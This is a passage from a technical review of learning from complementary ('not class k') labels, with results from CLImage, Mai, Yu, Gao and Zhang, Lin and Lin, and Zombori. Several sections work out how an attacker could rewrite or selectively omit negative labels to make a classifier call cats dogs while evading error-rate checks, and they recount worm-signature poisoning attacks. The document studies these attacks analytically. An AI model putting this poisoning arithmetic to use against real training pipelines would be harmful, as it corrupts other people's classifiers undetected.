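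The idealised learner therefore only roughly describes a network on CIFAR-10, and a real attack could need fewer or more rewritten labels. It would need fewer if the network already confuses the attacker's two classes. If a fifth of the images that the network pools with a cat are really dogs, some of those dogs' correct labels are already "not a cat" and none are "not a dog". By the same arithmetic as before, the attacker would then need to rewrite about 42 labels per 1,000 cats instead of 56. On the other hand, a network that memorises labels one image at a time may confine some of the damage to the images whose labels the attacker changed.

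With random errors, a learner that averaged over classes would lose no accuracy on CIFAR-10 until the error rate reached 1/K, or 10%. Ordinary training fails well below that limit. Mai and colleagues' network, which trained with the complementary loss, dropped to 38.7% accuracy at an error rate of 5%, compared with about 82% after they removed most of the wrong labels.

Memorisation probably explains much of this. Once the network assigns a 98% probability to "cat" for a photograph of a cat, the loss for a correct label such as "not a truck" is about 0.002, while the loss for the wrong label "not a cat" is 3.9. Late in training, most of the loss therefore comes from the wrong labels, and the network can reduce it only by learning to reject the right answer on those photographs. The pooling that normally helps the network then spreads the rejection to similar photographs.

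Beyond the limit, the predicted reversal occurs. When Mai and colleagues made 25% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on MNIST, while guessing would give about 10% on either dataset. The networks had learned to almost always avoid the true class. More data did not help, since accuracy was 0.1% even after the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 to a million images with altered copies.

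### Errors by honest people

*CLImage* provides the best evidence on how often people get negative labels wrong and how those errors affect classifiers. Wang and colleagues collected labels for the training images of four datasets. Two come from the CIFAR collections and have 50,000 images each, one with ten classes and one with 20. The other two, called CLMicroImageNet, come from Tiny ImageNet and have 5,000 images in ten classes and 10,000 images in 20. The researchers had first planned to use all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, but dropped that plan when the available methods couldn't produce a meaningful classifier even from perfect synthetic labels.

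Workers saw each small CIFAR image enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels. Wang and colleagues decided against asking them yes/no questions instead of offering four options, because the answers would have mixed positive and negative labels and probably contained more errors. They also considered leaving the true class out of the options, which would prevent wrong labels altogether, but someone who knew the true class would not need negative labels.

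Wang and colleagues collected three complete sets of labels, and the workers' error rates were steady across them: 3.98%, 3.88% and 3.93% on the ten-class CIFAR data, and 2.32%, 2.90% and 3.20% on the 20-class data. With 20 classes, the true class comes up half as often among four random options, so the lower rates don't mean that the workers were more careful.

An error rate therefore means little unless it is compared with its limit of 1/K, which is also the error rate of a worker who clicks at random. The workers made 61% fewer errors than random clicking on the ten-class CIFAR data and 44% fewer on the 20-class data. For positive labels that other researchers had collected on CIFAR images, the reductions were 78% and 73%. Negative labels have a lower error rate than positive labels, but it is closer to the rate at which the labels become useless.

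| Dataset | Classes | Wrong labels | Limit (1/K) | Error rate as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, ten classes | 10 | 3.93% | 10% | 39% |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 20 | 2.80% | 5% | 56% |
| CLMicroImageNet, ten classes | 10 | 5.19% | 10% | 52% |
| CLMicroImageNet, 20 classes | 20 | 3.21% | 5% | 64% |

All four rates are below the limit, so a learner that averaged over classes would still get every class right. To test actual training methods, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet on the first set of human labels for 300 epochs and compared it with the same network trained on uniform, error-free synthetic labels. For both, they used some true labels to choose the learning rate and the best epoch, and they repeated each run with four random seeds.

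With forward correction under the uniform assumption, accuracy on ten-class CIFAR fell from 64.19% with synthetic labels to 34.83% with human ones. The complementary loss is equivalent to forward correction and, as expected, had nearly the same drop, from 63.76% to 34.77%. The next table gives the results of forward correction on all four datasets. The "measured matrix" column is for a version that used the actual frequency of each negative label for each true class, including errors.

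| Dataset | True labels | Synthetic negative labels, uniform matrix | Human negative labels, uniform matrix | Human negative labels, measured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, ten classes | 82.80% | 64.19% | 34.83% | 38.13% |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 63.80% | 21.54% | 8.03% | 20.27% |
| CLMicroImageNet, ten classes | 68.70% | 36.30% | 23.85% | 30.15% |
| CLMicroImageNet, 20 classes | 63.90% | 12.57% | 6.33% | 10.60% |

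On the 20-class CIFAR data, accuracy fell to 8.03% with human labels, when guessing gives 5%. Only 2.32% of the labels used for training were wrong, less than half the limit. Replacing the uniform matrix with the measured one raised accuracy to 20.27%, nearly the level for synthetic labels. The human labels therefore still contained most of the information, but the network lost it because training with the uniform matrix assumes that errors never happen and that all wrong classes are equally common. This repair isn't available in practice, though, because Wang and colleagues needed the true label of every training image to calculate the matrix, and someone who has those labels can train on them directly.

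### Which feature of human labels does the damage?

Unlike the synthetic labels, human labels are sometimes wrong, favour certain classes, and may depend on the particular photograph as well as its class. For example, a blurred photograph of a cat might be mislabelled more often than a sharp one. Wang and colleagues removed these differences one at a time.

To test whether the particular photograph mattered, the researchers replaced each human label with a random one, drawn at the measured frequencies for that true class. This kept the error rates and label preferences the same on average but spread the errors randomly across photographs. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point with forward correction under the uniform assumption, and by no more than four points with any method on either CIFAR dataset. Whether wrong labels cluster on difficult images therefore seems to matter little,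 at least when honest workers make the errors.

Next, they deleted a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the wrong labels. Accuracy rose steadily towards the level for synthetic labels, until the gap disappeared for all the methods they tested. Finally, they added errors to uniform synthetic labels. Accuracy fell along almost the same curve as for the human labels, so the workers' preference for certain classes made hardly any difference to the best accuracy a network reached.

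The preferences made the networks overfit more. With the measured matrix, accuracy on ten-class CIFAR peaked at 38.9% but fell to 28.9% by the end of training. A user without true labels wouldn't know when to stop training, so 28.9% may be the more realistic figure.

Errors alone had a similar effect in a separate synthetic dataset, which combined uniform labels with errors that Wang and colleagues modelled on the human rate. Forward correction reached 37.1% on ten classes and 7.6% on 20, both close to the results with human labels. The similarity held only for ordinary losses. *Learning from Noisy Complementary Labels with Robust Loss Functions* (Ishiguro, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2022) proposed losses designed to withstand wrong negative labels, and some of these did much better on the synthetic errors than on the human ones.

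Collecting more labels from the same workers helped only partly. With three labels per image instead of one, accuracy under the uniform assumption rose from 34% to 43% on ten-class CIFAR but stayed at about 8% on the 20-class version. Extra labels reduce random variation in the counts but don't change the proportion of wrong labels, which determines the answer in the arithmetic.

### From accidents to attacks

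The *CLImage* results show that about 4% of wrong labels can almost halve a network's accuracy. They don't show that an attacker who controlled 4% of the labels could make the network call cats dogs. Accidental errors add "not a cat" to the labels on cats without removing "not a dog" in particular, so they weaken the right answer without promoting any chosen wrong one. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy over all classes together, and that accuracy could be the same whether the network called every cat a dog or spread its mistakes over nine classes.

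An attacker could change the answer by corrupting far fewer than 4% of the labels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 cats, of which about 556 would carry "not a dog" under the uniform assumption. Rewriting 278 of those labels, or 0.56% of the 50,000 in the dataset, would be enough in the idealised case. The overall error rate of the human labels would rise from 3.93% to about 4.5%. The error rates of the three honest sets of labels for the 20-class data already differed by more than this increase, so a check on the overall rate would be unlikely to reveal the attack. Overall accuracy would not give much warning either, since cats make up only a tenth of the images.

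Honest labeling mistakes reduce the number of labels an attacker has to change. If the average error rate applied to cats, 39 of every 1,000 cat images would already be labeled "not a cat" and about 107 would be labeled "not a dog". Changing about 34 of the "not a dog" labels to "not a cat" would make the two counts equal, compared with 56 if all the other labels were correct.

All these counts depend on the uniform assumption. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* calls it reasonable when nothing else is known about how the labels arose, while *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* criticises it as too strong. The workers in *CLImage* preferred to rule out vehicles, so "not a dog" is probably rarer on cats than one in nine. If only 60 of the 1,000 cats were labelled "not a dog", changing 31 of those labels to "not a cat" would make "not a cat" the more common of the two.

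A developer who has only negative labels would also find it hard to notice the problem. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the learning rate without true labels. In the worst cases, the resulting networks were less accurate than networks tuned with true labels, by about 22 percentage points on synthetic labels and about 11 points on human ones.

Wrong labels also distort the estimate of a classifier's error rate. With ten classes, the error rate estimated from negative labels is nine times the rate at which the classifier predicts the ruled-out class. A perfect classifier would predict that class on exactly the images whose labels are wrong, so its estimated error rate on the human labels for ten-class CIFAR would be about 35%. An attacker could make the estimate favour the worse classifier by changing every "not a dog" label on a cat to "not a cat", both in the training data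 and in the labels set aside for checking. A classifier that recognised every cat would then have an estimated error rate of 100% on the cats, while one that called them all dogs would have a rate of zero.

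## Can negative labels mislead when every one of them is true?

They can, but true labels alone are not enough to make an idealised learner prefer the wrong answer. By removing every "not a dog" from the labels on cats, an attacker can make such a learner rate "dog" as highly as "cat". To make it rate "dog" higher, the attacker needs something else, such as a few honest labelling mistakes or a network that already confuses cats and dogs. The numbers for this attack were calculated rather than measured in an experiment. Some support comes from experiments in which researchers randomly skewed true negative labels, with no attacker involved, and from a 2006 attack on a different kind of classifier.

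### A label that never appears

Suppose a training set has ten classes and every negative label is true, but no image is labeled "not a dog". The correct classifier has zero complementary loss because it assigns no probability to the class that each label rules out. A classifier that assigns 100% probability to "dog" for every image also has zero loss, because no label rules out "dog". So does an otherwise correct classifier that splits its probability for each cat photograph between "cat" and "dog" in any proportion. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor any of these classifiers over the others.

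The formula that recovers the true class from the label counts runs into the same problem. Among 1,000 photographs of cats, about 111 carry "not a dog" under the uniform assumption. If the attacker replaces these with other true labels and spreads them evenly, each of the eight remaining labels appears on 125 photographs. The estimates are then

- cat: 1 − 9 × 0 = 1
- dog: 1 − 9 × 0 = 1
- each of the other eight classes: 1 − 9 × 0.125 = −0.125

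The three numbers still add up to one, but probabilities can't be negative, so the labels can't have come from a uniform choice. Deleting the 111 labels instead of rewriting them gives the same three numbers.

It takes more true labels than false ones to mislead the classifier. Changing "not a dog" to "not a cat" narrows the gap between the two counts by two, while changing it to "not a truck" narrows the gap by one. So 56 false labels were enough to make dog the answer, while 111 true ones only produce a tie.

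An attacker who can only add labels can't raise the estimate for dog as high as the estimate for cat without using false labels. If the attacker never writes "not a dog", the estimate for dog rises only to the attacker's share of the labels, while the estimate for cat stays at 100%. Selecting among true labels is therefore mainly a threat when someone can rewrite or delete labels, or controls the options that other people choose from.

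### What breaks the tie

An attacker who writes only true labels can still mislead a classifier by relying on workers' honest mistakes. At the error rate in *CLImage*, 39 of 1,000 cats would already carry the label "not a cat", and 107 would carry "not a dog". The attacker has to change only about 68 of the "not a dog" labels into other true labels to make the two counts equal. A few more changes make "not a dog" the rarer label, so dog seems likelier than cat. If the attacker removes "dog" from the list of options for cats, they don't have to write any labels. Workers can then no longer answer "not a dog", but some still answer "not a cat" by mistake.

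True negative labels can also mislead when the network confuses two classes. In the earlier case, a fifth of the images pooled with cats are really dogs, and some of those dogs are correctly labelled "not a cat". If the attacker removes every "not a dog" label from the cats, the pool still has labels that count against cat but none that count against dog. The attacker doesn't need to remove them all, because about 84 changes per 1,000 cats would make the numbers of "not a cat" and "not a dog" labels equal.

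The table gives the idealised learner's estimates for 1,000 pooled images. In every row except the first, the cat images no longer have the label "not a dog".

| Labels | "Not a cat" | "Not a dog" | Estimate for cat | Estimate for dog | Estimate for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and correct | 0 | 111 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "Not a dog" removed | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | −12.5% |
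| Removed, with honest mistakes | 39 | 0 | 65% | 100% | −8% |
| Removed, and a fifth of the pool are dogs | 22 | 0 | 80% | 100% | −10% |

If "not a dog" is missing from the whole dataset and not just from the cat images, training pushes the network towards answering "dog". When an image is labelled "not a truck", gradient descent on the complementary loss lowers the truck logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. Every other class has some images whose labels lower its logit, but dog has none. At the start of training, when each class has a probability of 10%, the average step raises the dog logit nine times as much as it lowers any other. Answering "dog" to everything also brings the loss to zero, so training could settle there before the network learns to recognise cats. This is a prediction from the gradients, and a real network might learn to recognise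 cats first.

### Experiments with lopsided labels

Honest annotators may leave out some of the same labels that an attacker would. In an example from Yu and colleagues, people are more likely to label a handwritten 3 "not 1" than "not 8" because a 3 looks less like a 1. This habit leaves few of the labels needed to separate similar classes. The annotators' preferences in *CLImage* hardly affected the best accuracy, but stronger preferences can ruin a classifier.

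Yu and colleagues drew each class's negative labels from only three wrong classes, so every label was true. This helped forward correction but hurt the original 2017 method, which assumes that every wrong class is equally likely to be the negative label. With these labels instead of uniform ones, the original method's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 29.1% on MNIST and from 41.2% to 18.1% on CIFAR-10.

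Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Discriminative Complementary-Label Learning with Weighted Loss*, tested milder versions in which every wrong class had some chance of being named. For each true class, they randomly divided the nine wrong classes into three groups of three. In the "strong" setting, annotators would name each class in the first group 25% of the time, each in the second 8% and each in the third 0.33%. In the "mild" setting, the rates were 15%, 10% and 8.3%. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network on MNIST. Forward correction had no information about the true transition matrix in these runs.

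| Method | Uniform labels | Mild bias | Strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 92.5% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
| Forward correction, no matrix | 91.9% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| Discriminative, unweighted | 92.5% | 85.0% | 19.5% |
| Discriminative, weighted | 92.1% | 85.9% | 21.1% |

The counting formula gives some idea of why. Under the strong bias, it puts the true class at 100% and the three rarest wrong classes at 97% each. A learner that picked at random among these four nearly tied classes would be right 25% of the time.

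But near-ties can't be the whole explanation. In an intermediate setting, with rates of 22%, 8% and 3.3%, the formula still puts the true class 30 points ahead of its nearest rivals, yet the methods did about as badly as under the strong bias. Real networks seem more fragile here than the idealised learner. The figures also vary between studies, and in another, gradient ascent scored 33.8% under the same strong bias. The favoured classes were random, so none of these experiments steered the network towards a chosen wrong answer.

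### A method without a stated assumption

Gao and Zhang designed their discriminative method because they doubted that any fixed assumption about how people choose negative labels would hold in practice. The network outputs class probabilities p_1 to p_K. The method then applies softmax to the values 1 − p_k and treats the results as the probabilities of the negative labels, so less likely classes get higher probabilities of being ruled out. Training applies the ordinary log loss to the image's negative label.

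The weighted version multiplies this loss by 1 + (1 − p_k)/(K − 1), where k is the ruled-out class. A negative label therefore counts slightly more when the network already gives that class a low probability. With ten classes, the factor lies between 1 and 1.11, so it changes little, and the accuracies in the table are similar with and without it.

The softmax reintroduces an assumption about how negative labels are distributed. When the network assigns a probability of 100% to "cat", the formula predicts "not a cat" with a probability of 3.9% and every other negative label with 10.7%. No negative label can ever get a probability above about 11%, so the method cannot represent one that appears on 25% of a class's images. Lin and Lin (2022), in *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, similarly attribute the method's poor results on biased labels to an implicit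 uniform assumption.

Someone can deliberately mislead a classifier by choosing which true negative labels to attach. If cat images are never labeled "not a dog", the loss formula treats cat and dog the same on those images, and the loss is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 50%.

### Does it help to know the transition matrix?

Forward correction helps a great deal if its matrix describes the labels as the attacker left them. With the correct matrix, it reached 98.6% on MNIST in Yu and colleagues' three-label setting, compared with 29.1% for the uniform method. Under the strong bias, Lin and Lin measured 95.3% for forward correction with the matrix, slightly more than its 94.4% on uniform labels.

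The missing label does leave a gap in the theory. When "not a dog" never appears anywhere, the dog column of the matrix contains only zeros, so nobody can invert the matrix and Yu and colleagues' proof no longer applies. The rows look like this:

- The cat row has 0 for cat, 0 for dog and 1/8 for each of the other eight classes. The rows for the other non-dog classes follow the same pattern.
- The dog row has 0 for dog and 1/9 for each of the other nine classes.

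Averaging the nine non-dog rows gives the dog row. In the truck column, for instance, eight of the nine rows contain 1/8 and the truck row contains 0, so the average is 1/9, which matches the dog row. An image that certainly shows a dog therefore receives negative labels at the same rates as an image equally likely to show any of the other nine classes.

The matrix moves the problem from cats to dogs. Only "100% cat" reproduces the cat row, because every other class sometimes gets the label "not a cat", so forward correction can recover the cats. For a photograph of a dog, "100% dog" and "11% for each of the other nine classes" both fit the labels perfectly, as does any mixture of the two. An untrained network that gives all ten classes 10% already fits the dogs as well as possible, so their labels provide no reason to change it.

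Forward correction can work even when the matrix has no inverse. Yu and colleagues randomly generated such a matrix for MNIST, and forward correction scored 98.65% with it, compared with 98.63% with an invertible one. However, they require that no column be all zeros, so they advise collectors to make sure that each class appears as a negative label for at least one other class. If no image is labeled "not a dog", the dog column is all zeros and the condition is violated.

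Lin and Lin's method works despite the missing column if each image clearly belongs to one class. Their network learns to predict the probabilities of the negative labels. The method then picks the class whose row in the matrix is closest to that prediction, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences between entries. The cat and dog rows above are 2/9 apart, the same as any two rows of the uniform matrix. The method's error guarantee depends on the smallest distance between rows and doesn't require inverting the matrix, so the missing label doesn't weaken it. The method would still classify an image as a dog if it could equally well show any of the nine classes other than dog, but such images should be rare.

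This protection disappears when the developer supplies the uniform matrix instead of the real one. The labels on cats are then 2/9 away from both the uniform cat row and the uniform dog row, which is another tie. Lin and Lin's guarantee includes a penalty for using the wrong matrix, which here adds 2 to the bound on the error rate. Since an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

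If the attacker removes "not a dog" only from cats, the matrix stays invertible, and a learner given the changed matrix could in principle recover every class. But someone has to discover that the cat row has changed, and estimating the matrix requires some trusted true labels, often two to five per class according to Mai and colleagues. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* argues that collecting images whose true labels are certain is often unrealistic when only negative labels are available.

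### Bias by design

Bias isn't harmful in itself. When Mai and colleagues deliberately biased the labels and used a matrix that reflected the bias, accuracy rose from 6% to 46% on CIFAR-100 and from 4% to 32% on the 200-class Tiny ImageNet.

Chance alone can explain why some classes never appeared in the negative labels. If each of 100 groups of images gets a random list of four out of 100 classes, the probability that a particular class is on none of the lists is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, so one or two classes would typically be missing. Overall accuracy can be good even when results on those few classes are poor.

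Their theory explains the improvement by the uncertainty about the true class that remains once the negative label is known, averaged over all images. This average would not reveal the attack. With ten classes, it is 3.170 bits when the labels are uniform and 3.169 bits when "not a dog" never appears. The tampered labels therefore score slightly better than the untouched ones, even though a learner that assumes uniform labels can no longer tell dogs from anything else.

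The analysis also assumes that the choice of label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. Yu and colleagues make the same assumption, as do Lin and Lin, and an attacker can break it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cats are black, and the attacker removes "not a dog" only from those. This takes about 11 changes and lowers the share of "not a dog" in the cat row from 11.1% to 10%. The matrix would look almost normal, but if the network groups black cats together, cat and dog would be tied for all of them.

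### Labels at a constant rate

In *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*, Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2024) try to do without both the uniform assumption and the trusted images. Their method, SCARCE, assumes that labels are "selected completely at random". For each class k, a fixed fraction of the images outside that class get the label "not k", whatever those images show. The fraction can differ between classes, so "not a truck" may be common and "not a dog" rare. An image can have any number of negative labels, including none. The assumption suits yes/no questions about randomly chosen classes.

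SCARCE trains a separate yes/no classifier for each class on top of a shared network. To train the dog classifier, it needs the average loss on dogs, but no image carries the label "dog". It gets this average by subtraction. If π is the share of dogs in the dataset, then

π × (average loss on dogs) = (average loss on all images) − (1 − π) × (average loss on images labelled "not a dog")

This works because the images labelled "not a dog" are a random sample of everything that isn't a dog, so subtracting them leaves only the dogs. The developer must know or estimate π.

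On MNIST, SCARCE scored 91.3% with uniform labels, 91.0% in one of the four non-uniform settings, and between 81.9% and 89.5% in the other three. With the same labels and network, gradient ascent fell from 88.0% to as low as 56.9%. SCARCE also did well on the human labels from *CLImage*, although Wang, Ishida and colleagues say that those labels fit none of the standard assumptions. Using all three labels per image, it reached 42.0% with 10 classes and 20.1% with 20 classes, compared with 41.1% and 8.1% for the best of nine other methods.

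A deliberate selector breaks the assumption by applying a negative label at a rate that depends on what the image shows. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the selector applies "not a dog" at the usual rate to eight of them, including ships and trucks, but never to cats. The sample that SCARCE subtracts then contains no cats. The remainder counts each dog once, each cat once and each image from the other eight classes −0.125 times, as in the counting formula. The dog classifier therefore learns to output "yes" for cats, and it ties with the cat classifier, which also outputs "yes" for them. If the selector never applies "not a dog" at all, the last average in the equation covers no images and is undefined.

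A crowd worker could mislead a classifier without lying, just by skipping the question "Is this a dog?" whenever the picture shows a cat. Other workers' answers would dilute the effect, though.

### Correctly labelled worms

The idea of misleading a learner with true labels is older than deep learning. *Thwarting Signature Learning by Training Maliciously* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) described a "delusive" adversary, who supplies training samples that are all correctly labeled but whose contents mislead the learner. The main target was Polygraph, which learned to block computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. One version collected samples of a worm, found the byte strings they all shared, and blocked any traffic containing all of those strings.

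The attacker fills the worm with strings that the worm doesn't need. In the "dropped red herring" attack, each early copy contains 400 of these strings, so Polygraph's rule blocks only copies that contain all 400. The attacker then leaves one out, and the new copies get through. When Polygraph catches a new copy and updates its rule, the attacker leaves out another string. The rule stays useless until Polygraph has received 400 samples.

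Newsome and colleagues modelled the spread of such a worm among a million vulnerable computers. They assumed that Polygraph labelled every sample correctly and distributed each new rule instantly. Without the red herrings, the worm infected 4,990 machines before the system stopped it, but with them it infected 330,000. In another variant, each copy contains a random selection of the useless strings, so the attacker doesn't have to track the updates. This variant infected 305,000 machines in the model. In tests with Polygraph and a real web-server exploit, copies got through at the predicted rates.

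Polygraph also had a version that scored traffic by how much more common its strings were in worms than in harmless data. The red herrings didn't work on it, so Newsome and colleagues devised the "correlated outlier" attack. The attacker picks strings that appear together in a small fraction of harmless traffic and puts only some of them in each copy of the worm. The system learns to treat all the strings as suspicious. Harmless traffic that contains the full set then scores higher than the worm, so any threshold that stops the worm also blocks that traffic. Newsome and colleagues argued, without testing it, that spammers could do the same to email filters. Spam containing phrases from job offers might cause a filter to block real job offers.

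The red herrings and the missing "not a dog" both exploit gaps in the training data. Polygraph treated the useless strings as essential because every worm sample it was given contained them, and the image classifier is never given a label that rules out "dog" for a cat. But the worm's author controlled the samples themselves, as do later attackers who alter training images and keep the labels correct. Someone who can only choose among true negative labels has much less control, and needs honest mistakes or the network's own confusion to turn a tie into a wrong answer.

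## Why does the wrong answer come out with high confidence?

A wrong "not a cat" label lowers the probability of "cat", and the usual training rule moves most of that probability to whichever class was in second place, such as "dog". Further steps on the same label keep widening that class's lead. In a very simple model, this provably ends in near-certainty, though only after many steps. When a network learns from labels on many cat images, correct "not a dog" labels counteract the effect, so an attacker who wants a confident "dog" has to remove them. Most of this account comes from calculation. The few measurements of confidence come from training with noisy positive labels, and they mainly show networks becoming less confident.

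### What one training step does

The complementary loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the ruled-out class. A small rise in that class's logit raises p at the rate p(1 − p), and a small rise in the logit of another class j lowers p at the rate p × p_j. The loss itself grows at the rate 1/(1 − p) as p grows. Multiplying these rates gives the slopes of the loss:

slope for the ruled-out class's logit = p

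slope for the logit of class j = −p × p_j / (1 − p)

Gradient descent moves each logit against its slope, so a step of size 1 lowers the ruled-out logit by p and raises each other class j's logit by p × p_j/(1 − p). The fraction p_j/(1 − p) is class j's share of the probability outside the ruled-out class. These shares add up to one, so the total rise equals the fall.

A label that rules out a class lowers that class's logit more when the network assigns the class a higher probability. If the network gives a cat photograph a 65% probability of being a cat and a 3% probability of being a truck, the wrong label "not a cat" lowers the cat logit by 0.65, while the correct label "not a truck" lowers the truck logit by only 0.03.

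The remaining logits also rise by different amounts. A class with five times the probability of another gets five times the rise, so the ratio between their probabilities grows, whereas equal rises would leave it unchanged.

Suppose a four-class network assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 55% for cat, 35% for dog, 7% for truck and 3% for ship, but the photograph is wrongly labeled "not a cat". The table shows repeated steps of size 1 applied directly to the logits.

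| Steps | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship | Dog-to-truck ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 35.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 33.0% | 55.8% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 7.0 |
| 2 | 21.8% | 67.6% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 16.0% | 74.2% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 78.4% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 12.0 |

Dog leads after a single step. Truck gains a little at first and then declines, even though no label says anything against it.

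Someone who believed the label would rule out "cat" and rescale the other three probabilities to add up to one. That gives 77.8% for dog, 15.6% for truck and 6.7% for ship, and reading the same label again would not change these numbers. Training raises the probability of dog above 77.8% on the fourth step and keeps raising it, to 90% after 13 steps and 95% after about 40. The label gives no reason to prefer dog to truck more strongly than before, so all the confidence above 77.8% comes from the training rule.

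Progress slows because the size of each step is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to "cat". Getting from 95% to 99% would take several hundred more steps.

### Winner takes all

In *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) proved that this process does not stop short of certainty. They studied partial labels, each of which allows a set of classes, with a loss equal to −log of the total probability of the allowed classes. A negative label is a partial label that allows all but one class. If the excluded class has probability p, the allowed classes have total probability 1 − p, so the loss is −log(1 − p), which is the complementary loss.

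The theorem covers softmax regression, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the inputs, with no intermediate layers. It assumes the model trains on a single example with a fixed set of allowed classes. As training continues, the probability of the allowed class that was most likely at the start approaches 1. If several allowed classes start exactly tied for most likely, they split the probability equally, but random starting weights make exact ties very unlikely.

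The proof follows the ratio between two allowed classes, m and n. In the case of a negative label, one step of size λ changes it to

new ratio = (p_m / p_n) × exp(λ × (p_m − p_n) × p / (1 − p))

The exponent is positive whenever m is ahead of n, so the leader's advantage grows at every step. The slopes are never all zero while the logits are finite, so training cannot settle at any finite set of logits. The logits' sum never changes and the disallowed ones only fall, so at least one allowed logit must grow without bound. The leader's logit always gains more than a rival's, by a factor of at least the ratio of their starting probabilities. So even if a rival's logit also grows without bound, the gap between them does too, and the rival's probability goes to zero.

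In one small experiment, Zombori and colleagues trained a model on a three-class problem where the allowed set was A and B, which is the same as a negative label on C. C began with a probability of 70%. From three different starting points, the model always converged to whichever of A and B had the higher initial probability, even when they began at 13% and 17%. C took between 8,374 and 9,906 steps to fall below 0.01%, in line with the slow progress in the cat example. A network with ten hidden layers followed much the same paths, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

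The theorem also bears on the tie from the previous section, where cat images never get the label "not a dog", so any split of probability between cat and dog gives the same loss. Gradient descent still changes the split, because each "not a truck" or "not a ship" label raises the leading class more than the other. The effect is weak while the two are nearly level and grows as they separate. If the network initially leans towards "dog" on some cats, correct labels alone could turn that lean into a confident wrong answer.

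### Correct labels on other cats

A real training set contains other cat images, some of them labelled "not a dog". The same formula that strengthens the leading class also makes it vulnerable to these labels. Suppose that after the fourth step, with dog at 78.4% and cat at 12.5%, the network treats another cat labelled "not a dog" as the same image. One step on that label lowers the dog logit by 0.78, reduces dog's probability to 54% and raises cat's to 30%. This single correct label undoes more than two of the steps that built up the confidence. The label "not a truck" would change almost nothing, because truck's probability is already low.

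Zombori and colleagues tested a contest of this kind. They gave the same input two labels, one allowing A and B and the other allowing A and C, so that only A satisfied both. With three classes, these are the negative labels "not C" and "not B". They first trained the model for 20 steps towards B and C, then for 200 steps on the two labels. The model still found A, but slowly. The bad start mattered more when they added classes that neither label allowed. The model missed A in six of 30 trials with ten classes, and in all ten trials with 100 classes. But each label in those trials ruled out eight or 98 classes, so the failures are weaker evidence about labels that rule out only one.

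In another of their experiments, one class was allowed by all ten labels for an input, and ten rivals were each allowed by nine. Across 1,000 random starts, the ordinary loss did extremely poorly at finding the class that satisfied every label. Uniform negative labels on a ten-class problem are similar in that they allow each wrong class eight times in nine. The loss did better on CIFAR-10, however. When the labels allowed an average of 7.1 of the nine wrong classes, accuracy was lower than when they allowed fewer, but it didn't collapse.

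For a network that pools all the labels on a group of images, we can calculate how much confidence the labels support. Let c be the number of images labelled "not a cat" and d the number labelled "not a dog". If c + d is no larger than the count of any other label, the complementary loss is lowest when

probability of dog = c / (c + d)

and cat has the rest. If c + d is larger, the earlier counting formula applies. The table gives the result for 1,000 pooled images of cats under the uniform assumption.

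| Labels on the cats | "Not a cat" | "Not a dog" | Best-fitting cat | Best-fitting dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% random errors | 50 | 106 | 55% | 5% |
| 56 "not a dog" labels rewritten as "not a cat" | 56 | 55 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 rewritten in the same way | 100 | 11 | 10% | 90% |
| Honest mistakes, most "not a dog" labels replaced by other true ones | 39 | 20 | 34% | 66% |
| Honest mistakes, all "not a dog" labels replaced | 39 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

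To make the classifier highly confident in "dog", the attacker must remove nearly all the labels that count against that answer. After that, a few honest mistakes are enough to produce the high confidence. For the last row, the earlier counting formula gave estimates that a softmax can't output. There, a network reaches the lowest possible loss, zero, by answering "dog" with complete confidence.

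The theorem matters most where the network memorises a wrong label instead of pooling it with others. That case is close to the theorem's single example, and the network may become very confident in the second-place class. The network classifies a new photograph of a cat using the pooled labels, so its confidence should be closer to the values in the table. If this prediction is right, confidence on mislabelled training images could be a poor guide to confidence on new ones.

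### A loss that keeps the ratios

Zombori and colleagues designed an alternative, called Libra loss, that doesn't favour the leading class. For k allowed classes it is

log(total probability of the disallowed classes) − (1/k) × (sum of log p_j over the allowed classes)

The second term is lowest when the allowed classes have equal probability, and it counteracts the pull towards the most probable one. With a negative label and a step size of 1, the ruled-out logit falls by exactly 1 and every other logit rises by 1/(K − 1), whatever the current probabilities are. Equal rises preserve the ratios between the allowed classes' probabilities, and in softmax regression they do so exactly. Zombori and colleagues proved that any other loss that preserves these ratios, depends only on the allowed probabilities and treats them alike must be a function of Libra loss.

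In the cat example, Libra loss brings the probability of dog to 59% after one step, 72% after two and 76% after three. The probability then approaches 77.8% without passing it. The answer is still wrong because the label is wrong, but its confidence is no higher than the label and the starting probabilities justify.

Libra loss removes one kind of runaway but leaves another, because it lowers the ruled-out logit by the same amount on every step, however unlikely that class has become. The complementary loss lowers it less as the class becomes less likely. If a label wrongly rules out "cat", Libra loss could leave that class with almost no chance of recovering. The researchers saw overfitting in their first CIFAR-10 runs and fixed it by multiplying the loss by the total probability of the disallowed classes, which makes the updates shrink as the model comes to satisfy the label.

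They compared the losses on five real collections of partial labels. The task in Lost, Soccer Player and Yahoo! News is to name faces in pictures, in MSRCv2 to recognise objects, and in BirdSong to identify birds from recordings. The table shows accuracy for softmax regression ("linear") and a three-layer network, averaged over ten splits of the data. The ordinary loss is the one that reduces to the complementary loss for negative labels.

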